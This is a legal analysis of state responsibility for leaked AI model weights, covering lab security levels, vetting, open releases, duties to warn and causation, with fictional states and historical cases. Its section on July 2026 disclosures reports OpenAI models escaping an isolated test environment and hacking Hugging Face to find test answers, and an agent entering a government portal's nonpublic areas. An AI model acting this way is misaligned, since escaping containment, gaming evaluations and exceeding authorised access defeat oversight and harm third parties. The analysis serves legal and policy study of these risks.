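State A could object that much of this material does not bind it. RAND is a research organisation, the SL5 Standard is a private draft, and the EU code is optional even for companies. The companies' own policies are voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of 12 published policies covered the security of weights, but a company cannot create an international obligation for its government by publishing a policy.

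This objection is correct but limited. State B must base its claim on a duty that binds State A, such as the prevention duty. Showing that a lab fell short of SL4, or even broke its own policy, is not enough, and State B can use voluntary standards only as evidence of what that duty required in practice.

They can still be good evidence. If most leading companies had written policies on protecting weights, State A could not plausibly claim that nobody had thought of the problem. If several labs had reached SL4, it would struggle to argue that SL4 was impossible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the EU code might indicate the practices that would shape global expectations. A court could reach the same view if enough governments and companies followed the code, but one region's voluntary code does not establish a worldwide standard.

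An ambitious target is weaker evidence of what security was available than an established practice is. A court should not treat the SL5 draft as proof that SL5 was available in 2026, because the draft's target date is 2028 or 2029. Treating such targets as proof would also give governments and companies a reason to avoid publishing ambitious plans.

State A might also cite industry practice in its defence, arguing that it required as much as the leading labs planned to do. But companies have commercial reasons to do too little. AI Lab Watch explains that SL5 would slow development, so a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive. It quotes passages in which OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to lower their safeguards in some circumstances if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. A government can remove much of this problem by imposing the same rule on every lab in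 its territory. It can fairly point out that it cannot do the same for labs abroad, but it should still owe some care despite foreign competition.

### Theft by an intelligence service that nobody can stop

If State C's intelligence service stole the weights in an operation that no lab could have stopped, the theft alone would not put State A in breach. State B would have to identify a reasonable measure that State A had failed to take.

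The assessment should start with how the theft happened. An intelligence service that could defeat SL5 might have used only a routine operation against a lab at SL2, saving its best methods for a harder target. State A therefore cannot rely on State C's reputation to show that ordinary precautions would have made no difference. It needs evidence, such as the lab's logs or the findings of a government investigation.

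State A may argue that no company could have withstood State C, but the state's own resources also count. A government has counter-intelligence officers, classified knowledge of foreign operations and legal powers that companies lack. RAND and Thiergart et al. both expect that the highest level of security may require government help. If State A withheld help that it could reasonably have given, its argument that the labs could not manage alone would be weak.

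Building a new data centre or developing a better chip can take years, so State A may have had no way to secure the weights by the time it received a warning. But a government that knew in 2026 how long this work takes and did nothing would have a much weaker excuse in 2029. In that case, the most important omission may have occurred years before the theft.

State B could go further and argue that State A should not have allowed anyone to build a model that nobody could protect. A court would probably hesitate to accept this, because the prevention duty normally lets states carry on hazardous activities if they take proper care, and governments have not treated frontier AI as an exception. State B would be more persuasive if it argued only that State A could have limited the number of copies of its most dangerous weights, or kept them off connected systems until protection improved. State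 A could have taken these steps in response to RAND's 2024 conclusion that standard products and methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

### Vetting, access limits and prosecution

State A has more influence over insiders than over foreign spies, because employees live and work under its laws. It can require background checks, limit the number of people who can access the weights and prosecute anyone who steals them.

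*Vetting.* The EU code requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting and monitoring, with stricter levels for people who have more access. They describe this scheme as the closest that private companies can feasibly come to a government clearance programme, but leave open whether it would be enough.

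Thiergart argued in 2025 that the US government's clearance process was too slow for AI companies, and that many of their technical staff were not US citizens and might be impossible to replace. State A could reasonably decide not to require full clearance for every engineer, but it would be harder to justify requiring no checks on the few people who could copy the weights. Excluding foreigners would be a poor substitute, since it would keep out many trustworthy experts and do nothing about disgruntled citizens.

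*Access limits.* Even careful vetting cannot predict who will later become angry, indebted or vulnerable to blackmail. RAND therefore considers reducing the number of people with access critical to stopping insiders. Some of its experts thought that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND suggests that staff work with the model through software that makes the weights difficult to copy.

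A court should therefore hesitate to condemn State A for allowing 60 people access to the weights instead of 30. It could more easily find fault if State A had never asked how many people had access, or if the lab did not know.

State A should also check which potential attackers a company's own security standard leaves out. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic's standard excluded insiders who could request access to systems that process weights, a group that probably included many employees. Under SB 53, a company could publish such an exclusion and still comply with its own plan. If State A relied on the company's standard without noticing the gap, State B could argue that State A's rules did not match the risk.

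The EU code also treats a model that copies itself out of the lab as a kind of insider threat, and requires companies to run models in isolated environments. If a model escaped this way, State A would have no employee to vet or prosecute, so its defence would depend almost entirely on whether it had required proper containment.

If State A makes it a crime to copy covered weights and prosecutes offenders, it will deter some employees. But prosecution cannot retrieve the files, and someone acting out of conviction may accept the risk of prison. If the lab had let an employee copy the weights unnoticed, State A could not answer a claim by pointing to that employee's long prison sentence.

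### Accidents, unlawful releases and lawful open releases

Someone at the lab might release the weights by accident, by uploading the wrong folder or making a private storage account public. State A can reduce this risk with many of the rules it uses against theft, such as a register of copies and an alert when weights move to an unapproved device. A court would apply the four questions as usual. State A could not invoke *force majeure* simply because nobody intended the mistake, since employees make mistakes often enough for a government to plan for them.

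If State A requires safety tests before a lab publishes covered weights and the lab skips them, the lab's decision is still private conduct. State A has a good defence if it supervised the lab properly and the lab concealed its plans. The defence is weaker if the lab announced the release date and the regulator had the power to stop it, and weaker still if the regulator had let other labs break the same rule without penalty.

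A lawful open release is a harder case. State A may have enforced its law perfectly, so State B has to argue that the law itself was inadequate. Whether the release counts as a leak depends on how carefully it was done.

State A has good reasons to allow open releases, which help researchers and poorer institutions and make users less dependent on a few rich firms. State B may benefit too, since its hospitals could run an open model on their own computers to look for weaknesses without sending sensitive information abroad. The Prevention Articles support some weighing of interests, because they direct states negotiating over a hazardous activity to consider its benefits as well as the harm.

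Existing law also allows open release. SB 53 lets a developer publish weights once it has disclosed its risk assessments. The EU code requires the developer to find the risks acceptable first, and lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US federal review exempts American open-weight models. Many Chinese developers also publish their weights. State B would therefore find it almost impossible to show that customary law forbids open release in general, because states do not usually accept a prohibition that they ignore in practice.

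State B should therefore focus on how dangerous the particular model was compared with those already available. If people could already download something equally dangerous, the release added little risk, and State A has a strong defence. If the model was far more dangerous, State A needed to consider the consequences before allowing the release, because it could not correct the mistake later. RAND likewise recommends that the risks inform any decision to make a model public.

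The claim against State A would be strongest if its own evaluators had found that the model could disable hospital systems, and State A allowed the release anyway without weighing that result. If State A instead exempted the model from review, it might never learn what the model can do. Since due diligence includes a duty to seek information, State A could not rely on ignorance that its own exemption had caused. A better defence would be to show that another body had tested the model, or that State A had good reason to think the model was no more dangerous than existing ones.

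State A might reply that its constitution prevented it from restricting publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech under American law, and that any licensing system should protect free speech regardless. As in the *Alabama* arbitration, limits in domestic law would not excuse State A. But free expression is also a human right, so a court should not expect State A to ban all open models. It could more reasonably expect a narrow rule that required the most dangerous models to be tested before release and gave developers a quick appeal.

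### An assessment: SL3, two warnings and a theft

The following facts are again fictional. State A's law requires SL3 for all covered weights. Inspectors visit the lab every year and confirm that it complies. Two other labs in State A already operate at SL4, which is expensive and inconvenient but has not stopped their work.

In January, State A's security agency reports that State C's intelligence service is trying to break into AI labs. In May, State B sends State A evidence that the service has chosen one lab as its target. State A's officials file both warnings and change nothing. In September, State C copies that lab's model weights.

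State A does well on the existence of rules and on enforcement. It had a binding standard that was more specific than most current laws, and its inspectors made sure the lab followed it. If a criminal gang had stolen the weights by an unforeseeable method, State A would probably have a good defence.

It is less clear that the rules matched the risk. SL3 is mainly meant to stop criminals and insiders, but the January report concerned an intelligence service, the kind of attacker SL4 is meant to stop. The other two labs show that SL4 was technically feasible. State A could reply that what two rich companies can afford is not necessarily reasonable for every lab. It could also argue that SL4 may require different hardware and isolated storage, which the lab might not have been able to install by September. A court could well accept that State A did not have to achieve SL4 within eight months.

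It would be much less likely to excuse doing nothing. After the January report, State A could have told its labs about the threat, reviewed the SL3 rule and set a timetable for SL4. After State B's warning in May, State A could have alerted the lab within days, sent specialists to check its network and ordered it to delete unnecessary copies of the weights. The lab could also have suspended access for staff who did not urgently need it. None of these steps required SL4. Like the American warnings about the *Alabama*, the May warning was specific and came in time.

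State B would therefore probably establish that State A had failed to use due diligence. State B's best argument would be the ignored warnings. The difference between SL3 and SL4 would support that argument but might not be enough on its own.

Small changes in the facts could alter the result. If State A had ordered every lab in February to reach SL4 within 18 months, and had sent a team to help this lab in May, it would probably have met its duty even if State C still stole the weights in September. If the lab had deceived the inspectors about its security, State A could better defend its enforcement, but not its response to the warnings. If no lab anywhere had reached SL4, State B would lose most of its argument about the security level but could still rely on the simpler steps that State A failed to take.

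State A might produce evidence that State C used a top-priority operation that neither SL4 nor any of those steps would have stopped. That evidence would not make State A's inaction in May reasonable, but it would make it much harder for State B to show that the inaction led to the theft.

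## What the state must do once the weights are out

A state that took every reasonable precaution is not responsible for the theft of the weights, but it can still break international law afterwards. If its officials learn that a dangerous model has leaked and tell nobody, State B can complain about their silence even if the lab's security was adequate.

This claim is in one respect easier to prove than a claim about weak security, which depends partly on what the government should have foreseen. Officials who have read a report of the theft actually know about the danger. Albania's responsibility for failing to warn the British warships was based on the same kind of knowledge.

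No treaty lists a home state's duties after a weight leak, so State B has to derive them by analogy, mainly from the Prevention Articles. The International Law Commission describes prevention as covering the period before significant harm might occur, which includes the time between a theft and the first attack. The state's obligations can also outlast the hazardous activity, as when it leaves nuclear waste behind. Similarly, the danger from stolen weights remains after the lab deletes its own copy.

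State A could reply that the Commission never clearly included containment. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that the Commission's members disagreed over whether prevention covers measures taken after an accident. In 1994 they declined to approve a draft article that would have obliged states to make operators contain the harm. They approved it in 1995, but the final text of 2001 has no separate article on containment. State B can still rely on Article 3 of that text, which requires a state at least to minimise a risk that it cannot fully prevent. It can also cite Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's first special rapporteur on transboundary harm, who concluded in 1983 that a state where a danger arises owes other states a duty to contain it.

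State A does not have to get the weights back, only to do what it reasonably can in the time available.

### Finding out what was taken

As part of its duty to seek information, State A first needs to establish which model the thief copied, whether the copy is complete, and what the model can do without its safeguards. It should also check whether the thief obtained the decryption key, because an encrypted file is of little use without it.

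Most of this information comes from the lab, which may have no duty to report the theft. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report incidents in which their models break out and hack other systems. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states define reportable incidents narrowly, and California's definition leaves out a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone. State A could not use such a gap in its own law to excuse a late start.

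A good investigation can produce useful results quickly. When the hosting company Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But a skilled intelligence service may erase such records, and State A is not at fault if a competent investigation leaves some questions open.

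### Warning the states at risk

Article 17 of the Prevention Articles requires the state of origin to notify any state likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means, at its disposal", and to provide all relevant and available information. The International Law Commission explains that "without delay" means immediately upon learning of the emergency, and that an emergency can result from human conduct. The rule is without prejudice to any claims of liability, so State A can warn other states without admitting liability.

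The main obstacle is that Article 17 covers only emergencies concerning activities within the scope of the Prevention Articles, which apply to physical consequences. State B would therefore argue that customary law contains a wider duty to warn. The Commission lists similar rules in treaties on the sea, oil pollution, biological diversity and shared rivers. These rules show that governments accept a duty to warn in many fields, but none concerns software.

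Deciding whom to warn may also be hard. Unlike a chemical spill, which threatens the countries downstream, a model that anyone can download threatens almost every country with computers. State A could reasonably send a short notice to all governments and a detailed one to those it knows are targets. It should also send the detailed notice to State D if it has reason to think the gang operates there, because the warning would give State D the knowledge that triggers its own duty to act.

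State A should prepare its response before any leak. Article 16 requires contingency plans for emergencies, and the Commission's commentary mentions early warning systems and national points of contact. If a government needs a week to find the right foreign official to contact, it probably had no adequate plan.

The duty to warn can also arise long after a lawful release. An earlier United Nations draft treated prevention as including notification of risks that people recognise only later. If State A's evaluators discover that an open model can disable hospital systems, State A should warn other states, even if nobody could have known this when the lab published the weights.

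### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, and Swedish officials concluded that the source was abroad. The Soviet government issued a brief public statement that evening. By then, other governments had lost more than two days they could have used to start checking food and advising the public.

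No state brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union, so no court ruled on whether its silence was unlawful. Governments instead wrote the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which opened for signature on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Article 2 requires the state concerned to "forthwith notify" others, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986).

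The convention also specifies what to report, including the time and place of the accident, the protective measures taken or planned, and its "assumed or established cause". A government therefore has to report its best current explanation, even if it has not yet proved it. A similar notice for weights could identify the model, describe its dangerous abilities and give the suspected date of the theft.

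Both sides in a claim over leaked weights can cite the episode. State B can point out how quickly governments agreed that a dangerous accident calls for a prompt warning. State A can answer that governments needed a treaty to make the duty clear, and that no such treaty exists for AI. Governments also kept notification voluntary for accidents involving nuclear weapons, which suggests that states are reluctant to promise openness about their most sensitive technology.

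State B needs a warning at least as much as Sweden did, because Sweden's instruments could detect the fallout, but no instrument in State B would detect that someone had copied a file in State A.

### The disclosures of July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful comparison for how quickly an organisation can discover and disclose a danger, although it was not a weight leak. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. OpenAI could stop the tests and quarantine the weights of the main model responsible, which nobody could do with a stolen copy.

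Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the missed alert in June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
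| 11–12 July | The models run code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly confirms its models' role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

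Hugging Face warned its users and advised them to replace their access tokens before it had identified the attacker or finished assessing the damage. OpenAI (2026) called its 21 July findings preliminary, and a week later added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. Both companies gave an early warning and filled in the details later, as the nuclear convention requires of states.

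OpenAI made its public statement only two days after the July alert, but it had seen warning signs since May and has acknowledged that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. If a government's own evaluators missed similar signs, State B could argue that the government should have known weeks before it did.

The incident is less informative about the duties of the United States. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the matter, which both companies had already made public.

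A separate OpenAI incident in Australia went worse. According to the AI Incident Database, on 18 June an OpenAI agent entered nonpublic areas of a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. No personal Medicare information was known to have been exposed. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) puts the delay before disclosure at nearly three months. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

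This was also not a weight leak, and the delay was the company's, not the US government's. But a state that behaved the same way would struggle to satisfy Article 17, because a public inbox is hardly the fastest way to reach a government and an unfinished investigation does not justify saying nothing for a month.

### Warning without advertising the leak

State A may have good reasons for caution. If only State C holds the weights, criminals could learn from a public announcement that a copy exists and is worth looking for. A detailed list of what the model can attack could also help them choose targets before anyone has repaired the flaws.

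These are reasons to warn governments privately first, but they do not justify telling nobody. State A could contact other states in confidence, give software makers time to fix the most serious flaws, and then inform the public. Once the weights are freely available online, the people most likely to misuse them can already find them, and further secrecy mainly leaves hospitals unaware of the risk.

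Warning other states is harder when it could expose an intelligence source. State A may know about the theft only through an informant inside State C's intelligence service. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security. However, the International Law Commission describes it as a narrow exception to Articles 8, 12 and 13, which cover notification and the exchange of information in ordinary circumstances. The Commission does not mention the emergency rule in Article 17.

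Article 17, read literally, therefore has no exception for secrets. A court might still hesitate to require a government to endanger an informant, especially since the Prevention Articles are not a treaty. But the court would not need to require this. Even under Article 14, a state must provide as much information as it can, including a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. State B needs to know which model leaked and how to defend against it, and State A can usually explain that without revealing who stole the weights or how it found out.

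Sometimes State A would expose its source just by revealing that it knows about the danger. It could then be reasonable to delay the warning for a few days while it moves an informant to safety. In the meantime, State A could send out an ordinary-looking alert urging hospitals to fix particular flaws. It should record why it waited and reconsider the delay as the danger grows. Protecting the lab's share price or sparing a minister embarrassment would not justify waiting.

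### Helping other states prepare

A warning is of limited use to a hospital that doesn't know how to act on it. State A could explain how to recognize an attack by the model, or share the software flaws that the model found in testing. It could also ask the lab to give State B's defenders access to a comparable model.

Access to AI models can matter a great deal to defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It had to run an open-weight model on its own machines instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities. State A could press its labs to make similar arrangements for foreign hospitals.

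The legal basis for such help is weaker than the basis for a warning. Article 4 requires the states concerned to cooperate in good faith to prevent or minimise harm, but does not specify what help they must give. After Chernobyl, governments adopted a second convention, on assistance in nuclear emergencies. It requires a state that receives a request to decide promptly whether it can help, but not to agree. State B could probably show that State A had to share defensive information that cost little to provide, but not that it had to pay for new hospital computers.

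### Restricting copies and hosting at home

State A can act against copies within its jurisdiction, but it cannot delete those abroad. It can order websites to remove the files and order data centres not to run the model. It can also require the lab to secure its remaining copies and close the route the thief used.

Dias and Coco argue in *Cyber due diligence in international law* that due diligence may require a state to halt or remedy known cyber harms as well as prevent them. If a gang runs the leaked model on rented computers in State A, and State B identifies those computers to State A, State A has little excuse for leaving them running.

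Removing files from websites achieves less, as Meta found with Llama in 2023. State A might also face legal limits on censorship, and an order broad enough to stop researchers from studying the leak could do harm. A court should therefore expect State A to issue prompt, narrow orders against known copies, but should not blame it when new copies appear elsewhere.

### Investigation, prosecution and cooperation

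A state can breach international law by failing to pursue a criminal, even if it could not have prevented the crime. In the *Janes* case of 1925, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for failing to take proper steps to arrest the killer of Janes, an American mine superintendent, but not for the murder itself. State B can use the case only by analogy, because Janes was a foreigner living in Mexico, while the patients in State B never entered State A.

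Investigators in State A should preserve the lab's logs, question the people who had access and prosecute an insider if the evidence supports it. State C's officers are probably beyond their reach. A trial takes too long to protect any hospital, so exchanging evidence early matters more. State A may be the only state that can show how the thief got in, and State B has the computers that the gang attacked.

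The Prevention Articles require the state of origin and the states likely to be affected to cooperate. They encourage other states to help but do not oblige them to. If the stolen files are on a server in a country that is unlikely to be affected, State A can ask for their removal but may have to rely on that country's goodwill or on a separate treaty about criminal evidence.

### A warning on day 40

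In the worked example, State C copies the weights on day 0 and the lab reports this to State A's regulator on day 3. State A's evaluators already know that the model can break into hospital networks. The weights appear online on day 20, the gang attacks State B's hospitals on day 35, and State A first warns State B on day 40.

State B has a strong complaint about those 37 days of silence. By day 3 State A knew about the theft and understood the model's dangers, so it could have sent a short confidential warning then and the details later. With several weeks' notice, the hospitals could have fixed known flaws, restricted remote access and moved backups of patient records offline.

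State A might say that it was still investigating, which would explain an incomplete warning on day 4 but not a failure to warn at all. If it was protecting an informant, a court might accept some initial delay. That excuse would be much weaker after day 20, when State A could have warned about the online files without revealing how it had learned of the theft. State A's best legal defence would be that no binding rule required it to warn anyone about stolen software. This remains a serious argument because the emergency rule and the nuclear convention were both written for physical dangers.

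The result depends heavily on when State A learned of the theft. If the lab had hidden it until day 38, a warning on day 40 would have been reasonably quick, and State B would instead have to argue that State A should have had a law requiring labs to report thefts.

The date of the attack matters too. If the gang had struck on day 4, even a prompt warning might have come too late for the first hospitals, though State A would still have had to alert the others. If it had struck on day 60, State B would have had 20 days to prepare and would find it harder to blame the damage on the late warning. State A's delay could still have been a breach, like Uruguay's failure to notify in *Pulp Mills*.

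## Connecting the leak to the harm

To obtain compensation from State A, State B must show both that State A failed to use due diligence and that this failure caused State B's losses. The International Court of Justice treated breach and causation as separate issues in its 2025 climate opinion. A state can be responsible for a wrongful act that harmed nobody, but it owes reparation only for damage that the act caused.

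The general test for causation is also settled, but it is hard to apply to a leak because several other people act between State A's failure and the attack on State B's hospitals, and because similar models may soon be available to everyone.

### The date of the breach

A court may first need to know when State A broke its duty. Under Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues. With leaked weights, it is unclear what counts as the event.

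In the fictional case of the ignored warnings, State B warned State A in May, State A did nothing, and State C copied the weights in September. Suppose the gang then attacks State B's hospitals in November. A court could date the breach to any of these months.

State A's breach dates from May if its duty is simply to take reasonable measures, because it breaks that duty as soon as it fails to take them. The International Law Commission's description of prevention as an obligation of conduct supports this view, as does Uruguay's procedural breach in *Pulp Mills*. But Uruguay had made a separate treaty promise to give notice, whereas State B relies on a duty whose whole purpose is to avoid harm.

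September would be the natural date of breach under a treaty that required states to prevent leaks. It fits customary law less well, because the customary duty is to prevent significant harm to other states, and copying a file in State A does not yet harm State B. If the leak is the event, the breach is probably over almost at once, even though copies keep circulating. The commentary to the Articles gives the example of a duty to stop others from publishing certain information. Once the information is out, the duty may have no purpose left, so the breach does not continue, although its effects do. Leaked weights are more like published information than like the fumes in *Trail Smelter*, where the breach lasted as long as the fumes did.

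The best judicial authority supports dating the breach to November. The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually called the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, concerned Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. The Court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only when genocide begins. If the genocide never happens, a state that ignored the danger is not responsible. However, the duty to act starts as soon as the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. State A therefore could not argue that it had been free to do nothing until November.

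The Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and said it was not setting a rule for every duty of prevention. In the climate opinion, it again declined to give a general answer on timing, because that depends on the facts of each case.

The choice matters most to a state that is in danger but has not yet been attacked. Suppose State E's hospitals run the same software as State B's.

| Date of the breach | What completes the breach | State E's position before anyone attacks it |
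|---|---|---|
| May | Inadequate protection | It can complain before the theft and demand better protection |
| September | The leak | It can complain once the weights are out, and might claim the cost of emergency repairs to its software |
| November | Harm from the weights | It has no claim over the lab's security, though it can still ask for warnings and cooperation |

Nobody can recall the weights after September, so a complaint could do much good only before then, and the November date leaves State E without a claim during that period. That is a good reason to prefer May, but a court that followed the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment closely would not do so. In State B's own case, the court could avoid choosing a date, because all the possible dates have passed by November.

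The date could still affect which rules apply to State B's claim. If State A joined a treaty on lab security in October, State B could rely on the treaty only if the November date applied. Even then, the treaty would probably help State B little, because State A could no longer protect weights that the lab had lost the month before.

### Srebrenica: a breach without compensation

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men from Srebrenica within a few days. The International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, though it did not treat the killings as Serbia's own acts or find Serbia complicit. It rejected complicity because Bosnia had not proved that the authorities in Belgrade clearly knew genocide was coming when they supplied the killers. But Serbia had close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serbs, and the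 Court concluded that its leaders must have seen the serious risk. On 14 July a European Union negotiator had raised his concerns about Srebrenica with President Slobodan Milošević in person, yet Serbia did nothing to prevent the massacres.

Serbia said it had been powerless. The Court considered it irrelevant to the breach whether Serbia could prove that all the means reasonably available to it would have failed. One reason was that several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not.

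The Court could award compensation only if it was sufficiently certain that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty, and the evidence did not show this. According to an abstract in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*, the Court denied any causal link between Serbia's conduct and the losses, so Serbia did not have to pay. Bosnia received only a declaration that Serbia had broken the law.

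State B could likewise win a finding of breach but no compensation if it cannot show that acting on the May warning would have stopped State C.

State B has one advantage over Bosnia, which is that State A has legal authority over the lab. Serbia would have had to influence the commanders of another army, and the effect of such pressure is hard to predict. The American general Wesley Clark testified that Milošević said he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, but that Mladić had not listened. Milošević denied saying this. Suppose the logs show that State C copied the weights from an old backup that the lab no longer needed. If inspectors would have ordered the lab in May to delete that backup, State B can point to a specific measure that would have stopped State C from taking them that way.

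Even if diligence had only delayed the theft, State B might have avoided part of its losses. State A might argue, perhaps correctly, that a skilled intelligence service would have found another way in. But finding it could have taken months, and a stolen model loses its advantage as other models catch up.

Causation is simpler when the lab publishes the weights itself, because an order from the regulator would normally have stopped the release. It is also simpler if State B complains about a late warning, because State B then has to show only what its hospitals would have done with the extra time, not that anyone could have prevented the theft. If they would have moved their backups offline, experts can estimate how much damage that would have avoided. State B should therefore plead the late warning separately, even if the losses it can connect to the delay are smaller.

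### Uganda and the burden of proof

A later judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), is more favorable to victims, within limits. From 1998 to 2003 Uganda conducted unlawful military operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, occupying the district of Ituri and supporting rebels elsewhere in the country. The Court held Uganda responsible in 2005 and left the two governments to negotiate compensation. They failed to agree, so the Court set the amount in the 2022 judgment.

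The Court required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The state claiming compensation normally has to prove this link, but the Court reversed the burden for Ituri. As the occupying power, Uganda had a duty of vigilance there that extended even to rebels acting on their own account. It therefore had to prove that a particular injury in Ituri did not result from its failure to meet that duty. Uganda cited the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment and argued that Congo must show that vigilance would have prevented the harm. The Court rejected the comparison because the earlier case had not involved an occupation.

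Outside Ituri, Congo still bore the burden of proof. The Court awarded nothing for the acts of rebel groups that Uganda neither controlled nor had a duty to restrain. For one other group, which Uganda had unlawfully trained and supported, the Court examined each kind of damage to decide whether that support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause.

State B would like State A to bear the burden of proof, as Uganda did in Ituri. It can argue that a government has at least as much control over its own territory as an occupier has over someone else's, and that only State A could inspect the lab where the failure happened. State A has the stronger argument, because the victims in Ituri were in a district that Uganda controlled, whereas State A controls neither the gang nor State B's hospitals. The Court also tied its reversal of the burden closely to occupation, and it held in the climate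 opinion that courts cannot presume causation.

State B would have a better chance if it asked only that State A help explain the theft. The International Court of Justice accepts that it may apply the burden of proof flexibly when the other side is better placed to establish certain facts, and State A can usually find out how the thief entered the lab. State B would still have to prove what happened in its hospitals, and the Court will not presume that missing evidence would have supported the claimant.

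Congo lost most of its claim at this stage. It sought about $11 billion and received $325 million, including $225 million for harm to people, according to UN Geneva's *UN's top court orders Uganda to pay $325 million to DR Congo* (2022). Congo had claimed for 180,000 civilian deaths, but The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages* (2022) reports that the judges found no proof that Uganda was directly responsible for more than 15,000.

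The largest part of Congo's claim, more than $5 billion for damage to its economy as a whole, failed completely. CounterVortex's *ICJ: Uganda must pay conflict reparations to DRC* explains that Congo could not establish the causal link. State B should therefore concentrate on harm to identifiable hospitals and patients. A claim that the leak had slowed its economy or frightened investors away would probably fail too.

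The Court did not require exact figures or the name of every victim. In exceptional cases it may award a global sum, which is a single estimated amount for a whole category of damage. The evidence must leave no doubt that the wrongful act caused a real injury, even if it does not allow a precise valuation. The sum must lie within the range the evidence indicates, and the Court may take fairness into account. This approach would help State B if the gang had destroyed the hospital records needed to calculate the damage, but State B would still have to show that the leaked model had played some part in the attacks.

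The climate opinion confirms the causation test but does not make it much easier to satisfy. Some governments had argued that nobody could prove causation for a problem as diffuse as climate change, while others wanted courts to presume it. The Court rejected both positions and called its usual test flexible enough. Under that test, a court first decides whether climate change caused a particular event, which science can often answer, and then how much of the damage it can trace to a particular state. Foster describes this as a sketch of a pathway for establishing causation, which is fair because the Court did not apply the test to any individual state.

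State B's case would divide in a similar way. If police seize the gang's computers, experts can compare the files on them with the lab's original weights. The court then has to decide how much of the damage resulted from State A's failure to protect those weights. This is easier in one respect than tracing climate damage, because the weights came from a single lab, while emissions come from every country.

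### The thief, the publisher and the gang

Before any hospital suffered harm, State C stole the weights, someone put them online and the gang decided to use them. State A will argue that these deliberate acts broke the chain of causation.

Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, explains that international law traditionally separates factual from legal causation. Conduct is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it, and a legal cause if its connection to the harm is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Marques argues that a state cannot easily call an attack unforeseeable when it exploits known weaknesses in the state's AI systems, although a highly sophisticated or unprecedented method might break the chain of causation. The argument concerns states that use AI in their own cyber operations, so it applies only by analogy to a state that failed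 to supervise a private lab.

The analogy works best for the theft. State A had a duty to guard against thieves, so it would make little sense for a theft to end its responsibility automatically. In the Corfu Channel case, someone else may well have laid the mines, yet Albania still had to compensate the United Kingdom.

Publication is harder to link to State A's carelessness. An intelligence service that steals a model will often want to keep it secret, so State A could argue that it had expected espionage but not publication. The strength of that argument depends largely on how the files became public. If State C posted them within days to embarrass the lab, publication was a fairly obvious risk of the theft. If a hacker took them from State C's servers three years later and posted them, State C's carelessness would explain the publication better than State A's.

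The gang's attack was foreseeable if State A's evaluators had already reported that the model could break into hospital networks. It was less foreseeable if the gang found a use that nobody had tested or imagined. State A could also point out that Uganda was not automatically liable for everything a rebel group did, even though it had supported the group unlawfully. State B therefore has to connect the model to particular attacks, not just prove that the gang had a copy.

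The variants of the example have shorter causal chains. When an employee posts the weights, the theft and the publication are a single act. When the lab publishes them itself, only the gang's decision comes between the release and the harm.

Even if the causal chain is established, State A may not have to pay for all the damage. The International Court of Justice held in 2022 that a state does not escape its obligations merely because the damage had several causes. Citing the Corfu Channel case, the Court said that one actor may sometimes have to make full reparation, but that in other situations a court should divide responsibility among the actors. The judgment contains no formula for choosing between these approaches.

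State B would ask for full payment, arguing that nobody can neatly divide the damage to a hospital between the theft, the publication and the attack. State A would ask the court to assign part of the damage to State C, and perhaps to State D if officials there had knowingly tolerated the gang.

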